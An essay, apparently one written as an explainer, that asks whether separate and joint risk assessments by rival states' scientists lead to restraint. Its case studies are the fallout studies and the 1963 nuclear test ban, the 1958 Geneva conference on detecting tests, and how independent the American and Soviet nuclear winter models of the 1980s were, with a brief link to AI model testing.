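# Separate risk assessments by scientists of rival states as a route to AI restraint

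## Why agreement between rivals' scientists might restrain states

Governments rely on scientists to tell them how dangerous a weapon, a chemical or a new technology is. When a danger crosses borders, several governments may study it, including governments that distrust each other. During the Cold War and since, scientists working for opposed or competing states have separately studied radioactive fallout from bomb tests, damage to the ozone layer, acid rain and climate change. In several of these cases the scientists came to agree and governments later showed restraint, but it is harder to say how much the agreement contributed. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because state-backed bodies in the United States, Britain and China test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

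A government has reason to suspect a trick when a rival warns it of a danger, but it may believe its own scientists if they investigate and find the same danger. If both governments believe the danger is real, each has a reason for restraint, which means limiting or forgoing something a state would otherwise do, such as testing weapons, emitting a gas or training an AI model.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) summarise a view long common among scholars of international relations, that policymakers assume other governments release information to manipulate them and so are rarely swayed by foreign findings. A warning about a technology looks even more suspect when it comes from a rival that is behind, because that rival would gain if everybody stopped developing it.

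### Separate studies, shared reports and private meetings

Clark and colleagues define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. In parallel assessments, scientists answerable to different governments separately study the same risk and write their own reports. In a joint assessment, scientists from several states write a single report on a risk together. The best-known joint assessments are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. Eco-Business reports in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* that more than 660 scientists from 90 countries will write the three main reports of the IPCC's current cycle.

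A joint assessment pools expertise and gives every government the same text, but suspicious leaders cannot see what their own scientists would have concluded alone. Parallel assessments show this, though they duplicate work and the two teams may answer slightly different questions.

Scientists from rival states also meet unofficially, at conferences or in private discussions, where they speak for themselves and no government has to take responsibility for the result. Such meetings can spread ideas widely. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the international understanding of nuclear arms control to an American community of experts, whose theories and models spread to other nations. That spread may have been very good for diplomacy, but it makes the resulting agreement weaker evidence than it appears, because people who learned an idea from the same source tend to agree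 about it whether or not it is right.

### What independence adds

Convergence is agreement between assessments on a stated finding, within stated uncertainty. Two reports that agree only that a technology is "risky" have barely converged. Convergence should count for more when the assessments are more independent, meaning that one relies less on the other's data, models or assumptions and is less influenced by the interests of the other's sponsor.

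Two studies can be independent in their data, their modelling or their sponsors' interests, and can have one kind of independence without the others. If both teams use the same measurements, one faulty instrument skews both results. Teams with separate data may still run copies of the same computer model, or use the same guess about a crucial quantity in different models. Their sponsors may also want the same answer. Two defence ministries that both hope to build a weapon could each pay for a reassuring study and get matching results without sharing any data or code. The best-known claim of independent confirmation concerns Soviet studies of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would chill the planet, and it holds only if those studies were independent in all three ways.

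In a hypothetical case, leaders think a possible danger has a 20% chance of being real. A team that studies the danger will report it as real 80% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such possible dangers, 200 are real and 800 are harmless. The rival's team studies them all and raises the alarm over 160 of the real ones (80%) and 160 of the harmless ones (20%), so a danger it warns about has an even chance of being real. The home team then studies the same 320 cases.

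| Warnings received | Real dangers among them | Harmless cases among them | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's team only | 200 × 0.8 = 160 | 800 × 0.2 = 160 | 160 / 320 = 50% |
| Both teams, working independently | 160 × 0.8 = 128 | 160 × 0.2 = 32 | 128 / 160 = 80% |
| Both teams, but the home team repeats the rival's answer four times in five | 160 × 0.96 = 153.6 | 160 × 0.84 = 134.4 | 153.6 / 288 = about 53% |
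| Both teams, independent, and the home team's sponsor loses by the finding | 160 × 0.8 = 128 | 160 × 0.05 = 8 | 128 / 136 = about 94% |

In the row about repetition, the home team copies the rival's warning 80% of the time and does its own work in the other 20%. It therefore warns of a real danger with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and of a harmless case with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Because the team warns almost automatically, its warning raises the probability of danger by only about three percentage points. To an outsider, it would look the same as the independent confirmation that raised that probability to 80%.

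The 94% comes from a finding against interest, meaning a conclusion that harms the government or industry that paid for the study. The example assumes that scientists with such a sponsor are reluctant to raise the alarm, which cuts their false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. It also assumes, more generously, that they still catch 80% of real dangers, though pressure from above could easily make them miss some. If they caught only 40%, two warnings would still raise the leader's estimate to 89% (64 real cases against 8 harmless ones). But an all-clear from the same team would be weak evidence. It would lower the leader's estimate from 50% to only about 39%, while an all-clear from an ordinary independent team would bring it back to 20%.

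The reasoning so far assumes that the rival's team is honest. If leaders think the rival would issue a warning regardless of the truth, its warning leaves their estimate at 20%, and the home team's warning raises it only to 50%. The rival's report is then useful only because it prompted the home study.

### From finding to restraint

A leader who is 94% sure may still do nothing. Five things have to happen before a finding produces restraint:

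1. Scientists make the finding.
2. Leaders hear it.
3. Leaders believe it.
4. Leaders believe that the rival's leaders believe it.
5. Leaders act.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all five would happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is as invented as the other figures, but the calculation makes it less surprising that good science often changes nothing.

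The chain can fail before scientists publish anything. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Peter Haas (1992) cites work showing that funders' leanings and career prospects influence which questions researchers study. A ministry that fears a study's findings can decline to fund it. Political norms can also take over the scientific work itself, as in Haas's example of Lysenko's evolutionary studies in the Soviet Union.

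David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and others have studied what makes people listen to scientific assessments and believe them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that users judge an assessment by its credibility, relevance and legitimacy, so sound work alone is not enough, although scientists tend to assume it is. An assessment is credible if users think it is technically adequate and its sources are trustworthy. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a choice they face while they can still make it. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. An assessment has to reach some minimum on each of the three, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was meant to serve,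 and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from their regions.

People can judge the same assessment differently, so leaders in one country may accept a report that leaders in another reject. Most leaders cannot check the science themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they instead consider who took part, which institutions backed the work and whether "interests" seemed to drive it. This is the best theoretical reason for parallel assessments. Heads of government will learn little from a rival's computer code, but they may know and trust the people who run their own country's academy of sciences.

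Steps that raise one of these qualities can lower another. Scientists who keep their distance from politicians look more credible but often answer questions nobody in government has asked. The problem is worse between rivals, because close ties to a defence ministry may get a team's work heard at home but make it look like propaganda abroad.

It is unclear how far this research applies to adversaries. Cash and colleagues drew on water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where people disagree but nobody is deciding whether to give up a weapon. Clark and colleagues wrote that they meant to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. In a later reappraisal, *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge and Action* (2020), Cash and Belloy tentatively found the framework still useful in a "post-truth world". It works well as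 a checklist of what can go wrong, but it does not show how likely those failures are.

The fourth step, belief about the rival's belief, matters most when a state would be worse off restraining itself alone. Leaders could skip this step if a technology would ruin its user whatever anyone else did, but they usually need some sign that the other side takes the danger seriously. A secret study gives the rival no such sign, even if it fully persuades the government that commissioned it. A published study might, especially if its conclusion embarrasses the government that paid for it. Even then, some leaders will remain unmoved. Clark and colleagues note that people ignore new information when they think others respond only to power.

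Whether a state should restrain itself also depends on what it would lose by doing so. Suppose a country's losses from restraint would equal 60% of the harm prevented. Based on expected losses alone, a leader who puts the danger at 50% should carry on, and so should one whose estimate has risen to 53% after the copied confirmation. At 80%, the same leader should stop. Real decisions involve more than this calculation. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes programmes that networks of scientists supported but that eventually faltered. Observers have often attributed this failure to high-level politics and changing national interests. Agreement can even discourage cooperation. Haas cites international commodity arrangements, where governments concluded from new knowledge that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the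 effort to coordinate collapsed.

### Expert networks

Haas's own theory concerns the people who carry a finding through these steps. He calls them an epistemic community, which he defines as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they want to advance. Their shared beliefs about causes distinguish them from an interest group. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined those beliefs.

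Experts can gain influence when leaders are unsure, often after a crisis or a surprising discovery. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot easily tell what their country's interest in it is, so they ask experts. The experts explain the causes and rule out some options, which may change what the government thinks it wants. Some take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their ideas can outlast the crisis. When this happens in several countries at once, their policies may converge without any state having forced the others.

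National networks of scientists can merge into a transnational one through conferences, journals and joint research, which helps a finding reach leaders on both sides and helps each side see that the other believes it. But scientists who read the same journals and apply the same tests of evidence are less independent than their nationalities suggest, and so are their parallel assessments. Haas is concerned with the political influence of experts, and he says outright that the knowledge they agree on need not be true. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that the theory of epistemic communities has developed little since 1992 and that most research has looked only at groups of scientists.

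### The case that science follows policy

Many political scientists doubt that scientists' advice has much influence on states. In their view, leaders know what they want before they consult experts, and listen to those who help them get it. Haas describes this view and grants that governments sometimes call in experts to justify a settled policy, to spread the blame if it fails, or to excuse a decision to wait. He also reports that studies of scientists' effect on American policy and regulation found that it was slight and short-lived at best, and that early research on technical cooperation found governments no more willing to give up autonomy on technical matters than on security.

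This can happen without cynical motives. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a British Academy report that followed the Covid-19 pandemic, Oliver and Pearce point out that people's beliefs and values influence which evidence they regard as relevant.

If the doubters are right, rivals' scientists agree because political relations have already improved. Two governments that already want a deal fund studies, welcome the ones that support it and let their scientists meet. Their desire for a deal then leads to both the scientific agreement and the restraint, and neither causes the other.

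Haas replies that leaders facing an unfamiliar problem often do not know which course serves them, so they have no fixed preference for science to justify. Experts brought in for show have also sometimes steered policy in directions their patrons did not intend. The reply is strongest for new and confusing dangers, but weak where a government has invested years of money and prestige in one course. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can do.

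A treaty that follows a scientific agreement fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Haas and his fellow contributors tried to separate them by comparing policymakers' beliefs and actions over time, and by comparing countries with and without an active expert community. For rivals, the strongest evidence would be a government that opposed a limit, received an unwelcome finding from its own scientists and then changed its position while its other interests stayed much the same. Leaders' aims before the scientists reported are therefore more useful evidence than the agreements they later signed.

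## Radioactive fallout and the nuclear test ban, 1954 to 1963

In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion, reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), many physicians and biologists then charged that atmospheric tests would spread radioactive material worldwide and damage human heredity. The danger of fallout became the first argument for a test ban.

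The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric testing continued unchecked. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons, answered that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could be right, since a tiny risk to each person still means many deaths across the world's population. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American tests, published its own report on fallout in February 1955, and critics widely saw it as a biased defence of testing.

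### Two allied studies

In March 1955 the British prime minister directed the Medical Research Council, a government body, to appoint a committee on radiation hazards under Harold Himsworth, according to an American *Critique of British Medical Research Council*. The US National Academy of Sciences, a non-governmental society of eminent scientists, spent a year on a similar study. The two reports came out together in June 1956.

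In its press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that radiation from any source, including bombs, reactors, nature and medical X-rays, is harmful to life, and it called for lifetime exposure records for everyone. Six geneticists on its committee estimated that each roentgen, a unit of radiation exposure, would cause about one new harmful mutation for every 200 people. A fallout dose of 0.1 roentgen would then cause about 2,000 such mutations in the United States and 32,000 worldwide, while 100 to 800 times as many would arise naturally. Pauling's side could cite the number of mutations from fallout, while Teller's side could point out that it was small compared with the natural number.

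The British committee thought that external radiation from fallout was negligible at the rate of testing at the time, and worried more about radioactive strontium, which collects in bone. Both committees concluded that people got far more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout. They differed more over radiation's effect on lifespan. The Americans stressed that radiation shortens life, citing the early deaths of American radiologists, and American reviewers thought the British had understated this effect.

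The agreement is weaker evidence than two separate reports would normally provide. The Academy's scientists had negotiated their study with both the AEC and the Medical Research Council, so the two committees did not reach their conclusions in isolation. Both committees also served allied governments that wanted to continue testing. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022) cite letters from four members of the Academy's genetics panel as evidence that a third party wrote the panel's report to the public.

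Officials read the reports. On 15 June, within days of publication, President Eisenhower's special committee on disarmament asked for an analysis of them, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) delivered in July. The State Department sent its own *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956) to every US embassy. But neither report contained a finding that obliged a government to stop testing, and people on both sides of the argument over testing cited the Academy's work.

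### The United Nations committee

Soviet scientists joined the assessment of fallout through the United Nations. In 1955 the General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, with members from 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. The committee wrote a joint assessment from data supplied by governments and private bodies, and adopted it unanimously in June 1958.

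*Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, an N.Z. Press Association report from that August, gives the main conclusions. Even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps harm to the exposed person. Because the effects took so long to appear, large populations might suffer appreciable damage before anyone could trace it to radiation. The members admitted that their estimates might be too low or too high. They agreed that anything that reduced exposure, including ending contamination from nuclear explosions, would "act to the benefit of human health".

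The Soviet delegation wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to testing. It lost by ten votes to three, with only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic voting with it and India and Belgium abstaining. The majority held that such decisions lay outside the committee's work. India then proposed naming nuclear tests as the main current source of the worldwide rise in contamination, and the members split less predictably. The United States voted for the proposal, Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained. It failed with five votes on each side and five abstentions.

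The wording of the agreed conclusion was also a matter for diplomats. In the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, American diplomats at the UN discussed a Belgian draft that their superiors considered the best they could get. The telegram also lists tentative estimates, from the committee's draft, of the yearly harm from continued testing on the most pessimistic assumptions: 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects, a 120-fold range.

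Estimates of deaths from fallout depended on whether there was a threshold, a dose below which radiation did no harm. A tiny extra dose to billions of people would cause some deaths if there was no threshold, but might cause none if there was one. A United Nations (1958) working paper set out the calculation both ways. The committee had no time to study and accept it before its June meeting, but released it as useful to other scientists. Soviet and American members had therefore come to agree on the kind of harm fallout could do, but much less on how much harm it would do.

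### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Whatever the danger from fallout, neither government would give up testing if it thought the other could continue in secret. American negotiators wanted a working system of controls before any ban, while Soviet negotiators wanted the ban first. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed.

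By then Eisenhower was under pressure. The Soviet government had announced on 31 March that it was stopping its tests, nine days after finishing a very large series and shortly before a planned American one. He also had new scientific advisers who, as the National Security Archive records, were developing arguments for limiting tests and for the possibility of checking compliance. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

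The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the air, and that underwater sound would reveal tests at sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect. If the debris stayed buried, only seismic waves would reveal the explosion, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

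The delegates relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the fastest seismic wave, called the P-wave, should arrive everywhere as a push that lifts the ground. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward movement would rule out an explosion. But the first movement is easily lost in background noise, so identifying an event takes a stronger signal than detecting it. The Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five well-placed stations. They also objected to relying on stations run by the country under suspicion, because somebody could make a push look like a pull by switching a few wires in the instrument.

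The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise with a threshold of five kilotons, and the conference adopted a version of it with 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, gives the spacing as about 1,000 kilometres in earthquake zones and 1,700 in quieter continental areas. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 posts, each with 30 or more staff.

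This network was supposed to identify at least 90% of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to visit their sites. The delegates did not settle who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviet government wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto.

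Scoville thought the Soviet delegates generally made detection look too easy, and argued from simplified theory where the Americans used measurements. But the Soviets gave way to evidence. When they claimed long ranges for detecting explosions by sound, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with minor changes. They also agreed to sampling flights with foreign observers on board and conceded the principle of inspection.

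Before the conference, many American delegates suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. In weeks of arguing over instruments, they had learned something about Soviet intentions that they could hardly have learned from a published report.

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, issued the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower (1958) called its conclusion all the more important because the Soviet experts shared it. He offered to stop American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. All three nuclear powers hurried through a last round of tests, and the Soviet Union continued past that date. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President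 Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing too, and the moratorium lasted until the end of August 1961.

The moratorium is good evidence that agreement between rivals' experts can help produce restraint, because Eisenhower cited the agreement as a reason and acted on it within a day. But the experts had agreed about policing a ban, not about the danger of fallout, and they had written one joint report rather than separate assessments. Eisenhower also had other reasons to stop testing, since the Soviet halt had made him look like the obstacle.

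### How the agreement came apart

The experts had based their seismic conclusions on a single underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The United States set off several more in October 1958. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that, in the new readings, the first movement of the ground was harder to make out and the waves were weaker than the experts had assumed. Many more earthquakes would therefore look like a bomb of a given size, and the Geneva network would identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts had estimated 20 to 100.

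Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, worked out how a country violating a ban might hide a test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back without breaking, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton one. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. It also proposed improvements to the Geneva network, including 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones.

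Soviet officials refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they sent scientists to a second technical meeting. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth examined the verbatim records and found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation at both meetings, treated the 1958 report as a binding document. The Soviet scientists argued that the American seismographs did not match those it specified. They also rejected readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where seismic waves arrive faintly, while the Americans insisted on using them all.

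Such choices led to different formulas for the seismic magnitude, M, of an explosion of Y kilotons. The Americans arrived at M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet scientists at M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. At one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude 0.55 lower. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so the lower figure means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to tell apart from bombs. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists first estimated 7,400 and finally 3,000.

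Richards and Zavales give formulas that seismologists derived decades later from many more explosions. The comparison is rough because the two delegations also disputed which magnitude scale to use.

| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet, 1959 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada test site, published 1981 | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
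| Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

A small explosion in Nevada produced seismic waves about halfway in strength between the two delegations' estimates. At the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, explosions produced stronger waves than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion was approximately zero a year, compared with Romney's estimate of 100 to 500.

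In March 1960 Soviet engineers detonated 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and Soviet scientists reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. That is about what seismologists would now expect, but Latter did not accept the report because it lacked confirmatory details. Although the Soviet measurement was correct, the Americans could not use it because they could not check it.

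Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that American officials had told their delegation to disagree. The data allowed several interpretations, and each delegation settled on the one that suited its government. Decoupling was a partial exception on the American side, because Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented the theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. Their joint presentation made the theory harder to dismiss as a political trick, and the Soviet scientists eventually admitted that it was valid in theory, though unproven in practice. The meeting still ended without a joint statement, and the three delegations attached separate accounts of their views.

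### The 1963 treaty

The diplomats nearly got around the scientific dispute. In February 1960 American negotiators proposed banning all tests except underground explosions below magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet side accepted most of the plan, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government ended the moratorium and began its largest test series so far, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. The Americans resumed testing two weeks later. The four nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

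In August 1962 American and British negotiators offered a choice of two treaties, a comprehensive ban with inspections or a partial ban that left underground tests legal. The Soviet government rejected both. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a partial ban, and for the first time he did not insist on an accompanying moratorium on underground tests. Foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, along with any other nuclear explosion that spread debris beyond the testing state's borders. It had no provisions for verification. When American officials in Moscow tried to arrange a meeting between their one seismologist and his Soviet counterparts,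 they were told that all the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable.

The UN Information Service credits the UN committee's first two reports, of 1958 and 1962, with laying the scientific grounds for this treaty. The order of events makes it hard to give them the main credit. Soviet and American scientists had agreed on the nature of the hazard by June 1958, but their governments did their heaviest atmospheric testing after that. In April 1959, Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests, and Khrushchev refused it. The Soviet position changed between August 1962 and July 1963. The best-documented event in that period is the Cuban missile crisis, which Richards and Zavales say convinced both governments that they needed better relations.

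Public alarm probably did more than the committee's estimates to keep the negotiations going, but scientists had done much to raise that alarm. In the autumn of 1958, delegates in the United Nations General Assembly cited both worldwide concern and the committee's report as reasons for urgency. After the talks collapsed, international pressure, including an emotional appeal from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, brought the negotiators back in March 1962. That spring, fallout levels rose around the world, and several scientists warned that milk supplies might need protection from radioactive iodine.

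Verification explains which tests the treaty banned better than it explains the treaty's timing. The tests that caused most fallout were also the ones that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so a treaty designed to protect health would have banned much the same tests as one designed to be easy to police. Verification was not the only obstacle to a full ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a number of inspections, and the American military chiefs backed the partial treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued.

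Both governments gave up less by accepting the partial ban in 1963 than they would have in 1954. American weapons scientists had waited up to three weeks for safe winds in 1956, and worry about fallout had then pushed them to learn to test underground. American strategy was also moving away from very large warheads, which reduced the need for atmospheric tests. In the three decades after the talks, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, or about one a week.

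## How independent the American and Soviet nuclear winter studies were

For almost twenty years after the 1963 treaty, which dealt with fallout from tests, researchers who studied nuclear war itself looked mainly at blast, heat, radiation and damage to the ozone layer, and largely overlooked smoke. Then in 1982 and 1983 several groups calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could cause a nuclear winter. One group, in Moscow, got results similar to an American team's, and scientists in both countries described them as independent confirmation. Gouré (1985), in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American team's best-known member, thanking Soviet colleagues for organising this confirmation. The Soviet group independently tested one part of the theory, but it took its atmospheric model, war scenario and smoke estimates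 from Western work.

### How smoke could cool the ground

Nuclear weapons exploded over cities would set fire to buildings, fuel, plastics and asphalt. These fires produce soot, tiny black particles of carbon that absorb sunlight, and their heat carries the soot upwards. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so how long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Soot heated by sunlight warms the air around it, and the warm air rises, carrying the soot with it. This process, called lofting, can bring soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, where no rain removes it.

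The soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, which warms the upper air and cools the surface. Land cools fastest because it stores little heat. The oceans release their heat slowly, which keeps coasts milder than continental interiors. Warm air over cold air also hinders the rising currents that make rain, so less smoke washes out. Dust from the explosions cools the surface less because it mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

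Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, call the basic science of nuclear winter uncomplicated. The quantities are much harder to estimate. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a secret 1984 CIA assessment that the agency has since released, warned that estimates of the smoke from a given war might vary by a factor of ten or more.

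### The studies of 1982 and 1983

The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the question in 1982 in *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They used the journal's scenario of a war in which about 14,700 warheads exploded with a combined force of about 5,700 megatons. They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, along with large amounts of oil and gas, and estimated that the smoke would cut sunlight at the ground by a factor of 2 to 150. Accounts differ on what they concluded about temperature. Robock and colleagues report that they left open whether the surface would cool or warm, but Gouré (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, says they predicted significant cooling.

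Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan were already studying how dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. They added smoke after Crutzen and Birks pointed it out, and published their study, known by their initials as TTAPS, in December 1983. Its baseline war involved 10,400 warheads totaling 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the megatonnage used on urban and industrial targets, and put 225 million tons of smoke into the air.

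The TTAPS team used a one-dimensional model, which follows a single column of air and leaves out winds, coasts and oceans. In the baseline case, less than 5% of sunlight reached the ground in northern middle latitudes for over a week. Temperatures fell by up to 30°C within a few weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months. The team also modelled an attack of only 100 megatons on about 100 cities. With different assumptions about smoke, this produced nearly the same initial cooling, but for a shorter time.

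Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov worked at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow. They used a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. Each cell covered 12 degrees of latitude and 15 degrees of longitude, or about 1,300 by 1,700 kilometres at the equator. The grid had only two layers, reaching up to about 12 kilometres, so the model contained almost no stratosphere.

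Simulating one year took about 40 hours on their BESM-6 computer. Aleksandrov estimated that an American Cray-1 supercomputer could do it in about eight minutes. The two men ran a single 400-day simulation of a 10,000-megaton war. In it, the average temperature over land in the Northern Hemisphere fell by as much as 15°C and took about a year to recover. Temperatures over the United States fell by about 40°C.

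| | TTAPS | Aleksandrov and Stenchikov |
|---|---|---|
| War | 5,000 megatons (baseline) | 10,000 megatons |
| Model | One column of air | Three-dimensional grid with two layers |
| Ocean | None | Upper ocean included |
| Largest cooling | Up to 30°C in the middle of a continent | 15°C on average over northern land; about 40°C over the United States |

Soviet spokesmen said the Soviet results for the first 20 days closely matched the American ones. But the studies assumed different wars, and a temperature in the middle of a continent is not comparable with an average over all the land in the Northern Hemisphere. Both the American and Soviet studies predicted months of severe cooling over land, though they did not agree on a figure.

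### What the Soviet study borrowed

The Soviet paper openly described its model as an ocean model combined with the two-level Mintz-Arakawa atmospheric model, an American model that RAND had documented in 1971. Aleksandrov, a mathematician, had gone to the United States in 1978 to study such models. He went back in 1980 and 1982, and during his visits he used a Cray-1 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. According to the CIA, he also obtained two versions of a general circulation model. This helps explain how the Computing Centre finished its study in about four months, when it would normally have taken years in the Soviet Union.

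In April 1983 the TTAPS team showed its results to a small group of scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Aleksandrov was the only Soviet scientist there, and he later acknowledged taking his values for the smoke's effect on light from what he called the Sagan group. He took his scenario of a 10,000-megaton war from an early TTAPS draft and his figure of a million square kilometres of burning forest from Crutzen and Birks. In August Gouré asked Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and the main promoter of the research, why Soviet scientists offered no data of their own. Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way".

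Soviet scientists had little choice about the war scenario, since secrecy kept them from publishing their government's war plans. The lack of physical data is harder to excuse. Sagan asked Soviet colleagues for measurements of debris from Soviet nuclear tests and smoke from large Soviet fires, but by September 1984 Turco had seen no substantial data from them.

The Soviet finding also suited the Soviet government, which could use an alarming forecast in its campaign against new American weapons. The CIA concluded that the Soviet work was "more replication than verification", but noted that a few Western scientists considered it original and independent.

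The main critics also had reason to play down a theory that cast doubt on large nuclear arsenals. Gouré worked for a defence contractor, and the US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both his reports. The CIA wrote its assessment with intelligence officers from the defence and energy departments. But Turco, whose own study gained from Soviet support, also called the Moscow simulation "a very weak piece of work, crude and seriously flawed".

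The most useful account of the shared smoke figures comes from Tarko, a colleague of Aleksandrov's. In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, Tarko describes a meeting in early 1983 at which leading climate scientists, including Aleksandrov, agreed on a joint scenario for how much smoke there would be, how high it would rise and how large its particles would be. Tarko still insists that Soviet and American scientists made their forecasts independently.

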